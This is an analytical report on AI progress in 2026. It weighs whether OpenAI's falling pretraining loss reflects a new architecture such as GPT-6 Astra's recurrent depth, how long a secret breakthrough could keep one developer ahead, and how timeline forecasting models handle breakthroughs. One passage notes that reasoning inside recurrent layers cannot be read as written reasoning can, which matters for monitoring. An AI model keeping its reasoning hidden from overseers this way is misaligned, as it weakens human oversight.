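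METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusual access to internal data, but much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The trend in a graph from that assessment depends heavily on which models one includes. The graph plots Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and shows a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it using only public models, only Opus models, and the largest model family at each date. In dprkay's view, the data fit well with a jump at Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump without a change in slope, but a jump followed by a steeper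 slope is harder to rule out.

The rate of progress before an apparent break can also be misleading. OpenAI's flagship models gained only 2.6 ECI points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, with little emphasis on making them smarter. Some of the later acceleration may therefore have come from OpenAI returning to the goal of improving capability.

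### OpenAI's losses in 2026

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 contain a sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a bent line to the 13-model series, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The yearly decline in loss rose from 0.022 to 0.156 at the break, in February 2026. Getting from GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 to the 0.76 that OpenAI associates with its mathematical breakthroughs would take more than six years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one.

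The sevenfold ratio depends on the fitting method. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

The earlier trend was also less steady than a straight line suggests. Overfeed.news reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08 by March 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, two months after the break, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. OpenAI had therefore only returned to a loss it first reached 14 months earlier, and most of the new progress came after GPT-5.5.

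The scaling curve suggests how strange a sevenfold acceleration would be if pretraining had previously been improving at a healthy rate. On a fixed curve, the reducible loss $R$ falls at a rate that depends on the yearly growth factor of effective compute, $g$:

$$-\frac{dR}{dt} = \alpha\,R\,\ln g$$

For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, $\ln g$ has to be seven times as large, so $g$, the yearly growth factor of effective compute for pretraining, has to rise to its seventh power. If effective compute had been growing 5× a year, it would now have to grow about 78,000× a year. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, 17× would be enough. Most likely, OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled, unless a new method changed the exponent or the floor of the curve.

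### Explaining the fall in loss

**Delayed work.** gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break mostly reflects a backlog of improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved this, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and use a compute overhang in a few increasingly large runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so the runs would fit in that time if some overlapped.

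gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It accounts for the long plateau as well as the sudden fall. It also makes a prediction, because a backlog eventually runs out. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, delayed work will become a much less convincing explanation.

Larger training runs probably contributed, and they are also part of gw's account. But the published series plots loss against time, so we can't use it to tell a larger run from a more efficient one. Steady growth in compute would not by itself make loss fall faster, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

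New architectures, optimisers and training data could all lower the loss without more compute. Data is an especially strong candidate because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A company that trained on more code would get a lower loss on this test even if its architecture hadn't changed. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as choosing how much code to include in the training mix.

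AI agents that help with research could have sped up the search for better methods. But OpenAI estimated that its agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026, and work on a model released that spring must have begun months earlier, with weaker agents. AI assistance is therefore an unlikely cause of the first fall in loss, though it may have helped sustain the decline later in the year.

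The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Some of the random error cancels out in comparisons because every model predicts the same text, but a small set may still be unrepresentative.

A change in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, could also distort the graph. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total loss of 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00. Without a correction, real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have looked like a plateau. That would exaggerate the later acceleration, but it would not explain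 a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and other material, correcting for their tokenizers, and found that the choice of text hardly affected the relation between loss and capability. This weakens the objection for open models, but OpenAI may still have trained its models unusually heavily on code.

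Of these explanations, delayed work combined with larger training runs fits the published evidence best. One of the delayed improvements might have been a new architecture, but the loss series can't show how much it would have contributed.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in the ECI

Anthropic's losses provide a partial check. If the main cause was a backlog at OpenAI, Anthropic should have no equally sharp break, but if it was AI assistance or a widely known invention, both companies should have sped up. After Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December 2026, METR updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

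The comparison therefore partly supports both sides. OpenAI's plateau explains part of its dramatic break, but it can't explain why another company also seems to have sped up. The companies used different test data, so nobody can directly compare the sizes of the two changes.

The ECI doesn't show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI's best ECI score rose 6.2 points in the six months before February 2026 and 5.5 points in the five months after, or about 13 points a year in both periods. METR's capability index, the MCI, doesn't show a break then either.

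METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a long series of output tokens, for example to work through a problem. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while pretraining loss measures only prediction.

A break in the loss trend may not show up in the ECI. Suppose a company gains 14 ECI points a year. At first, 2 of those points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of long outputs. Later, 9 come from prediction and 5 from long outputs. The loss starts falling much faster, but the ECI keeps rising at the same rate.

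This fits OpenAI's history, in which reasoning models improved rapidly while loss stayed flat. But the note's explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. The ECI's margins of error are also wide enough to hide a moderate acceleration over a few months. If the hypothesis is right, a new architecture could greatly improve pretraining without producing a visible break in the ECI, as long as progress in post-training slowed at the same time.

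### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, is the most interesting recent candidate for an architectural jump because it reportedly uses recurrent depth. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through a stack of layers. With recurrent depth, the output of a block of layers goes back in as its input, and the same layers process it again:

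$$h_{i+1} = f_\theta(h_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, r-1$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's internal representation of the text after $i$ passes, $r$ is the number of passes, and $f_\theta$ is the block, whose parameters $\theta$ stay the same on every pass.

Suppose a network has 4 opening layers, a block of 24 layers that it runs four times, and 4 closing layers. It stores the parameters of 32 layers but applies 104 layers to each token, which gives it more steps of computation before it chooses the next token. It also uses 3.25 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 32-layer network, so comparing the two at equal size would make the repeated-block design look better than it is. A fair test would give the ordinary network the same total compute, which it could use for more layers or more training text.

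OpenAI has said that Astra's depth of computation is at most twice GPT-4's. That is a modest increase, since a reasoning model runs its layers again for every token it writes, and an ordinary model can double its sequential steps by writing one more token. The comparison isn't exact, because the internal representation carries much more information than a written token. People also can't read internal reasoning as they can written reasoning, which matters for monitoring. Still, doubling the depth is far less than giving a model thousands of hidden reasoning steps.

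Astra's lead over other models varies widely by benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests logic puzzles and generalization, it scored 99.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 7.8%. But Raschka (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra was not far ahead on two independent composite indices from Artificial Analysis, one for coding agents and one for general ability.

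The ECI's formula shows roughly how unusual the ARC-AGI-3 result is. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME and GPT-5, which is 24 ECI points higher, scored 91%. On an equally steep benchmark, going from 7.8% to 99.9% would take about 32 points, or more than two years of progress at 14 points a year. ARC-AGI-3 may have a much steeper curve, so that a small general improvement is enough to solve nearly all of it. If not, Astra gained something that helps much more with these puzzles than with other tasks.

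Recurrent depth could be that improvement, since puzzles often need several steps of reasoning, but other things probably changed too. Raschka found Astra exceptionally good at using a computer through its graphical interface, and cites reports that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning. Extensive practice on interactive tasks could explain such a gain without a new architecture. The harness may also affect the results. Developers usually build a model and its main harness together, so Raschka thinks tests with a standard harness may underestimate Astra.

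Astra's design also can't easily explain the break in OpenAI's losses, which began about seven months before Astra's release, unless earlier models already used recurrent depth. Loss could still help test the design, because recurrent depth operates every time the model predicts a token. If it improves the model's predictions, the benefit should appear in the loss. Written reasoning, by contrast, doesn't lower a model's pretraining loss, according to OpenAI.

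### Data that would settle the question

Raschka would like OpenAI to plot its losses against training compute instead of dates. If all the models fell on one curve, larger training runs would be enough to explain the decline. If the newer models fell below the old curve, something else must have improved, though that could be the data or the optimiser rather than the architecture.

Researchers can separate these possibilities with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. For Astra, they would compare versions with and without recurrent depth at several model sizes and tune each version's settings separately.

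| Data | Result that would support architecture | Result that would support another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against training compute | New models fall below the old curve | All models lie on one curve, which points to compute |
| Ablation of the new design at several sizes | The gain disappears without the design | The gain remains, which points to data or training method |
| Loss per character of text | The break keeps its size | The break shrinks, which points to the tokenizer |
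| Loss on many kinds of text | Loss falls on all of them | Loss falls mainly on code, which points to the data mix |
| Benchmark scores with a fixed limit on output tokens | The gain remains with very short outputs | The gain appears only with long outputs, which points to post-training |
| Start dates of training runs and of each new method | The break begins with the new design | The break begins earlier, or several delayed methods arrive together |

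Only the ablation tests architecture directly. The rest of the data would mostly rule out other explanations, and even a perfect match in timing could be a coincidence.

Developers already have much of this information, but it is also what their competitors most want to know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An outside evaluator might therefore learn that a new architecture caused a break but not be free to publish the evidence.

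## Whether a secret breakthrough could give one developer a lasting lead

AI companies guard information about new architectures because they expect secrecy to protect their lead. But a new architecture may be hard to keep secret, since its central idea could take only a few minutes to explain. How long the developer who discovers it stays ahead depends on how quickly rivals can copy the idea and on what the developer gains before they do.

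### The parts of a lead

To catch up, rivals have to learn that the idea works, find out or rediscover how to use it, and train a model with it at full scale.

Suppose a company starts a four-month training run with a new design on 1 January and releases the model on 1 May. Rivals need two months to work out the details and four months to train. If the idea leaks on the first day, they release their models on 1 July, two months behind. If they first hear of it when the model comes out, they release on 1 November, six months behind. Secrecy during the training run triples the lead, although the design is no harder to copy.

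Knowing that a competitor's idea works can help a developer a lot, even without the details. Developers have far more promising designs than they can test at frontier scale, so learning of a competitor's success helps them choose which to test. A developer that has already experimented with the same design may need to know little else.

Training time depends on compute. A company with a large cluster of suitable chips can start training as soon as it understands the method, while one that first has to buy chips and find electricity could fall much further behind.

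### A tenfold gain kept secret for six months

Suppose two companies have equal compute, and effective compute at both grows at the recent rate of 50× a year, including 10× from efficiency. One finds a design with a tenfold gain, worth about seven months of ordinary progress, and keeps it secret for six months. If research continues at its usual speed, that company stays ten times ahead for those six months, and its lead disappears when the rival adopts the design.

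The result changes if the better model also speeds up the leader's research. Let $a$ be the usual yearly growth in efficiency, $s$ the leader's research speed relative to its rival's, and $\tau$ the number of years that the secret lasts. The advantage left after the rival has copied the original design is

$$R = a^{(s-1)\tau}$$

With $a = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this gives:

| Leader's research speed | Advantage just before copying | Advantage after copying | Months of ordinary progress |
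|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10× | 1× | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 18× | 1.8× | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 32× | 3.2× | 3.5 |
| 3 times | 100× | 10× | 7.1 |

The leader would have to triple its research speed to be as far ahead after others copied the breakthrough as it was at the start. The figures also depend on how fast efficiency normally improves. If it improves 2× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a leader that doubled its research speed would keep an advantage of only 1.4×.

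Faster research doesn't necessarily make the lead keep growing. If every later discovery also leaks after six months, rivals always have the leader's older discoveries plus their own recent ones, so the lead stays roughly constant. If the original design lets rivals speed up their research too, this lead disappears within another six months.

### How quickly earlier ideas spread

Mixture-of-experts spread slowly even though the design was public. Google researchers published their LSTM version in January 2017. Mixtral-8x7B, a popular open-weight transformer with this design, came out almost seven years later, in December 2023. The delay probably came more from the difficulty of training such models, and from how little the design helps small models, than from lack of access to the idea.

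Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and described its general approach, but kept the training recipe and the model's full reasoning private. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and an account of its method, in January 2025. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at release, which is exactly the time since o1-preview's release. But OpenAI must have had the method before it released o1-preview, so its head start was longer than 130 days. R1 also scored three points below the full version of o1 on the ECI.

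Recurrent depth was hardly a secret. Google researchers had published a version of it, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI might be using the technique in Astra, a few days before the model's release. By 10 September, the brokerage Huatai Securities was telling investors that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had made effective depth a priority for scaling and finished its first experiments, according to 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026). Rivals had lacked evidence that the idea worked in a frontier model.

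OpenAI's use of the technique may also have made it more acceptable. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reports that several safety experts expected other companies to follow and go further. Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later.

Astra's overall lead was short. In October it shared the top ECI score with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month as Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic hasn't said whether these models use recurrent depth. If they don't, Anthropic caught up without copying the design, and keeping an architecture secret can't prevent that.

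### The lag of open-weight models

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Raschka counted the days since a closed model first matched or beat Kimi's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

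The ECI gives similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in 2025 and, in a 2026 update, four months for models released since January.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, Barry reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models.

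The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may tune their models for public tests, in which case the three-month figure is too low.

Measuring the lag in days can also hide a large difference in quality. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, counting from the release of GPT-4o. That figure would be the same however far GPT-4o outscored Llama. On SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o with 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

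These lags are only a rough guide to how long a new architecture would stay secret. They start when a company releases a model, which may be months after the discovery. On the other hand, the leader's closest rivals are usually other closed developers, which can catch up sooner than the makers of open-weight models. An open-weight developer may also match a score with better data or more compute, without learning the leader's method.

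### How rivals find out

People can take an idea to another company without taking any documents. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI in June 2026. Shazeer now leads OpenAI's research on architecture. Less than two years earlier, in August 2024, Google had made a $2.7 billion deal to bring Shazeer and several colleagues back from the start-up Character.AI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

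Such researchers bring judgement about what works at scale. 凤凰网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) describes an interview in which Shazeer explained that improvements that work at small scale may fail in the largest models or when combined. Someone who knows which ideas failed at one company can save another from trying them.

There is no public evidence that Shazeer passed on any of Google's secrets. Astra came out less than three months after the announcement, probably too soon for him to have influenced its design much. But other senior people may take similar knowledge elsewhere. After further changes at Google in August, a former employee quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) predicted that more talent would leave.

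OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this contrast to argue that frontier developers' advances now spread mainly through employees who change companies, and also through leaks and independent rediscovery.

Chinese developers still publish a lot of research, including Moonshot AI's work on Kimi Linear. A closed American company can use those ideas while keeping its own secret, so the decline in publication favours the companies that publish least. But reading a paper isn't enough to make a method work. Moonshot AI credits attention residuals with part of the improvement in Kimi K3, yet the method did badly when Tencent retested it. Rivals may lack the settings and experience they need, which can protect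 a developer's lead for a while even after it publishes.

A leak may reveal little more than the general idea, as the report about Astra did. That could be enough for rivals that had already tested recurrent depth, but they would need much more for a completely unfamiliar algorithm.

A released model gives rivals some clues about its design, because customers can measure its speed, price and performance on different tasks. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. This copies some of the model's abilities without revealing its architecture.

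People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* Moonshot AI's reply that Kimi K3's gains came from the company's own architectural work, including a form of linear attention and a new mixture-of-experts design. 佘 also notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the claim that distillation explains everything, but the defences may not have been very effective, and Moonshot AI has a reason to stress its own inventions because it has been accused of copying.

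### Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "Lock Down the Labs", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He wrote that companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so competitors with enough money could build similar models. The leading companies had since stopped publishing, just as they were looking for methods to follow ordinary pretraining. He expected a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked.

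He assumed that efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly 3×, a year. At that rate, rivals would need two to four years of ordinary efficiency improvements to make up a secret advantage of 10× to 100×. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10× a year, they would need one to two years.

Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets if they tried. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens needed the implementation details of any particular breakthrough. He compared AI companies with quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour-long conversation. The comparison has a weakness, because AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell millions of people access to the output of their methods.

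The open-weight lag hasn't widened as he expected. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, released a month after the essay, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But he made an exception for leaks, which he thought were likely because security was so poor. A short lag could mean that secrets leaked, that rivals rediscovered the methods, or that the secrets were worth less than he thought. We can't tell which from the lag alone. Better security would lengthen a developer's lead if rivals were catching up through leaks, but would do little if they were rediscovering the methods independently.

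### Who benefits after the idea spreads

Rivals can learn a method and still remain behind. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ that its developer invests in compute:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$, and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Either improvement has an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper, and a performance effect, which lets a developer get a better model for the same money. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

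Suppose three developers have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, and some ability requires 1,000 units with current methods. If all three get a tenfold efficiency gain, only the largest can build a model with that ability. After another tenfold gain, the second developer can build one too, but the largest then has the equivalent of 10,000 units, still ten times as much as the second.

While a breakthrough stays secret, only its discoverer gets the gain. If a developer with a tenth of the largest developer's compute finds a tenfold improvement, it matches the largest developer's effective compute, but it falls back to a tenth as soon as the idea spreads. A small company could therefore find the next architecture and lead only briefly, or not at all.

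The gap can close when better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which computers have read with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly helps the leader while others catch up. In trading or law, by contrast, a tiny advantage over an opponent can bring most of the reward. The leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because switching products is inconvenient or its size lowers its costs.

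A gain that grows with scale helps large developers even more. If two developers both use LSTMs, which have a scaling exponent of 0.067, the one with ten times as much compute has about 14% less reducible loss. If both use the modern transformer, which has an exponent of 0.093, it has about 19% less. With LSTMs, it would need about 24 times its rival's compute to get the same advantage. The smaller developer might also overlook the new design in its own tests, because the gain is smaller at small scale.

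### When a lead would last

A lead based on architecture would last longest if the design were unlike anything rivals were testing, and if using it at scale required knowledge that only a few people had. Recurrent depth met neither condition very well. A brain-like learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects might meet both, though its discoverer would have fewer outside papers to learn from and might take longer to scale it up.

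Unequal access to compute could preserve a lead even after a leak. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. An American company with a new design that needs a lot of compute might stay ahead of Chinese rivals for a long time, but other large American companies could copy it much sooner.

Some advantages are also harder to copy than a design. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using feedback from their users for reinforcement learning. A rival that learned the method would still need the users. If a breakthrough attracted those users, the developer could keep an advantage from their data even after the secret got out.

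The leader could also delay release and use the model only for its own research. In the earlier example, a leader that doubled its research speed and kept the secret for a year would still be ten times ahead after rivals copied the original design. But it would have to keep even the model's capabilities secret. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at building cyberattacks. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's open-weight model could also build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Epoch AI's tests also show that GLM-5.3 is strong in this area.

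A developer that kept a breakthrough completely secret would give up the revenue and user feedback that a better model could bring, while its rivals continued to earn money and buy chips. Secrecy would make sense mainly for a company that expected the model to speed up its research enormously, or that already had enough money to pay for its next training runs.

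## How forecasting models represent a breakthrough

Forecasters can allow for a breakthrough they can't describe, whether it hasn't happened yet or a leading company is keeping it secret from them. They can model it as a separate event with its own probability or as extra uncertainty about a smooth curve. Most well-known models of AI timelines take the second approach or leave breakthroughs out.

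### Smooth curves with an uncertain destination

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Cotra derived the requirement from comparisons with biology. Better algorithms then reduce it at a steady rate:

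$$C_{\text{required}}(y) = C_{2020} \times 2^{-(y-2020)/h}$$

Here $y$ is the year and $h$ is the requirement's halving time. Cotra put $h$ at two to three years and capped the total reduction.

This formula excludes a sudden fall in the requirement. It can represent a breakthrough only through the starting value, $C_{2020}$, which is extremely uncertain. The anchors run from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation of one human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, the computation of all the brains in evolutionary history. Someone who expects a brain-like algorithm can put more weight on the lifetime anchor. That makes the forecast earlier, but the predicted progress is still smooth.

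Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. In her model, a new design with a tenfold efficiency gain equals seven to ten years of algorithmic progress. The same gain equals one year of progress at the rate Epoch AI recently gave as its best guess for efficiency improvements of all kinds.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model also starts from a compute requirement, but adds AI's effect on research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of AI research tasks, which makes efficiency improve faster. The most important parameter for a jump is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them.

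Davidson's central value for this gap was about 10,000×. At the recent growth rate of 50× a year, crossing it would take 2.4 years, even if AI didn't speed up research. A gap of only 10× would take seven months. The model therefore represents the possibility of a jump only implicitly, through the width of its distribution for the gap. Its formula for software efficiency contains no sudden steps, although one could add them by hand. On a log scale, a tenfold gain would cover a quarter of Davidson's central gap, while a gain of 7,000×, the extrapolated advantage of transformers over LSTMs at current scale, would cover nearly all of it.

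AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews both models before presenting a new one. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have both improved faster than expected. Updating the inputs to reflect this, without adding a breakthrough, gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson later excluded the largest breakthroughs from this kind of calculation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress could follow once AI fully automates AI research. Their central parameter, $r$, measures the returns to software research. Forethought, which published the paper, explains that progress keeps accelerating only if $r$ is greater than 1.

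Davidson and Houlden find that ten years of progress in a single year is plausible but unlikely. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a further efficiency gain of about 30 orders of magnitude or a major paradigm shift, which they consider the more likely of the two. Such a shift would bring large gains with little growth in effective compute as measured within the new paradigm, though the increase could look enormous or even infinite when measured within the old one.

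### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Its December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

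The model represents software progress as

$$E = C\,S, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\,R$$

where $E$ is effective compute, $C$ is training compute, $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research effort. Research effort depends on how many experiments the company can run and on its researchers' "taste", meaning how well they choose and interpret experiments. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises.

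Efficiency can grow very fast under this equation, especially once AI contributes to $R$, but it can't jump. A forecaster could add a breakthrough by multiplying $S$ by ten on some date. But the growth rate of $S$ is $R/S^{\beta}$, so if $\beta$ were 0.5, the jump would cut the later growth rate by about two-thirds unless research effort also rose. In the model, the breakthrough would have the same effect as a tenfold gain from ordinary research, which uses up ideas. A real change of architecture might instead create many new easy improvements.

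The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values, producing a wide range of smooth curves. They then adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made these changes mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, so most of the uncertainty he added was about delays.

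Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, considered modeling new paradigms more explicitly by giving them a percentage chance each year of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend, which this report would call a random trend break. He thinks current AI may lack the ability to keep learning after training and the ability to learn from little data. But he isn't sure that AI needs either ability to automate research, and he expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI automates it. On this view, breakthroughs would be more a result of rapid progress than a cause of it.

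The project has revised its forecasts several times since. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. If $u$ is the speed-up now, $u^*$ is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $d$ is the doubling time of $u-1$, the simplest version gives a waiting time of

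$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2× now and 20× at the Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 21 months, or a date in spring 2028. Here too, a breakthrough could affect the forecast only by changing one of the estimates. The August update also made the forecasting model simulate training runs, so new methods help only after a developer has trained an AI model with them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

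Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7×. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had predicted less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

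All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The change didn't depend on a new architecture. A wide distribution of smooth curves had still covered too narrow a range of speeds of progress, and the forecasters couldn't establish why.

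In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have updated too quickly. METR's evidence concerns AI research, where AI companies can run their own experiments. It doesn't show whether an AI that is superhuman at research would soon match experts in fields where data are harder to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration.

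### Waiting for an event

Davidson had taken a very different approach in 2021, in a report on semi-informative priors. It treats every year since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. The estimated chance of success starts low and falls with each failure. If $p$ is the chance on the first trial and $n$ trials have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

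$$P = \frac{m}{m+n+1/p-1}$$

Davidson's central value for $p$ was 1 in 300. After 65 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, that value gives a 16/380, or 4%, chance of success in the following 16 years. His overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was higher, at 8%, because he also considered versions that count trials by the amount of research or compute.

This model represents the jump explicitly, because in it AGI either exists or doesn't. But it doesn't represent smaller breakthroughs or partial progress, so a year that produced GPT-4 would count as a failure, just like a year with no progress. Davidson meant the model as a starting point for people who wanted to set aside detailed evidence about AI, so it is of limited use for assessing a particular architecture.

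Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten concerns the next paradigm instead of AGI itself. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. The chance of still waiting after another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{still waiting}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance was nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median was 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. Alexander's formula is Davidson's with $p$ close to 1. A low $p$ represents strong initial doubt that success will come soon, while Lindy's law uses only the time already waited.

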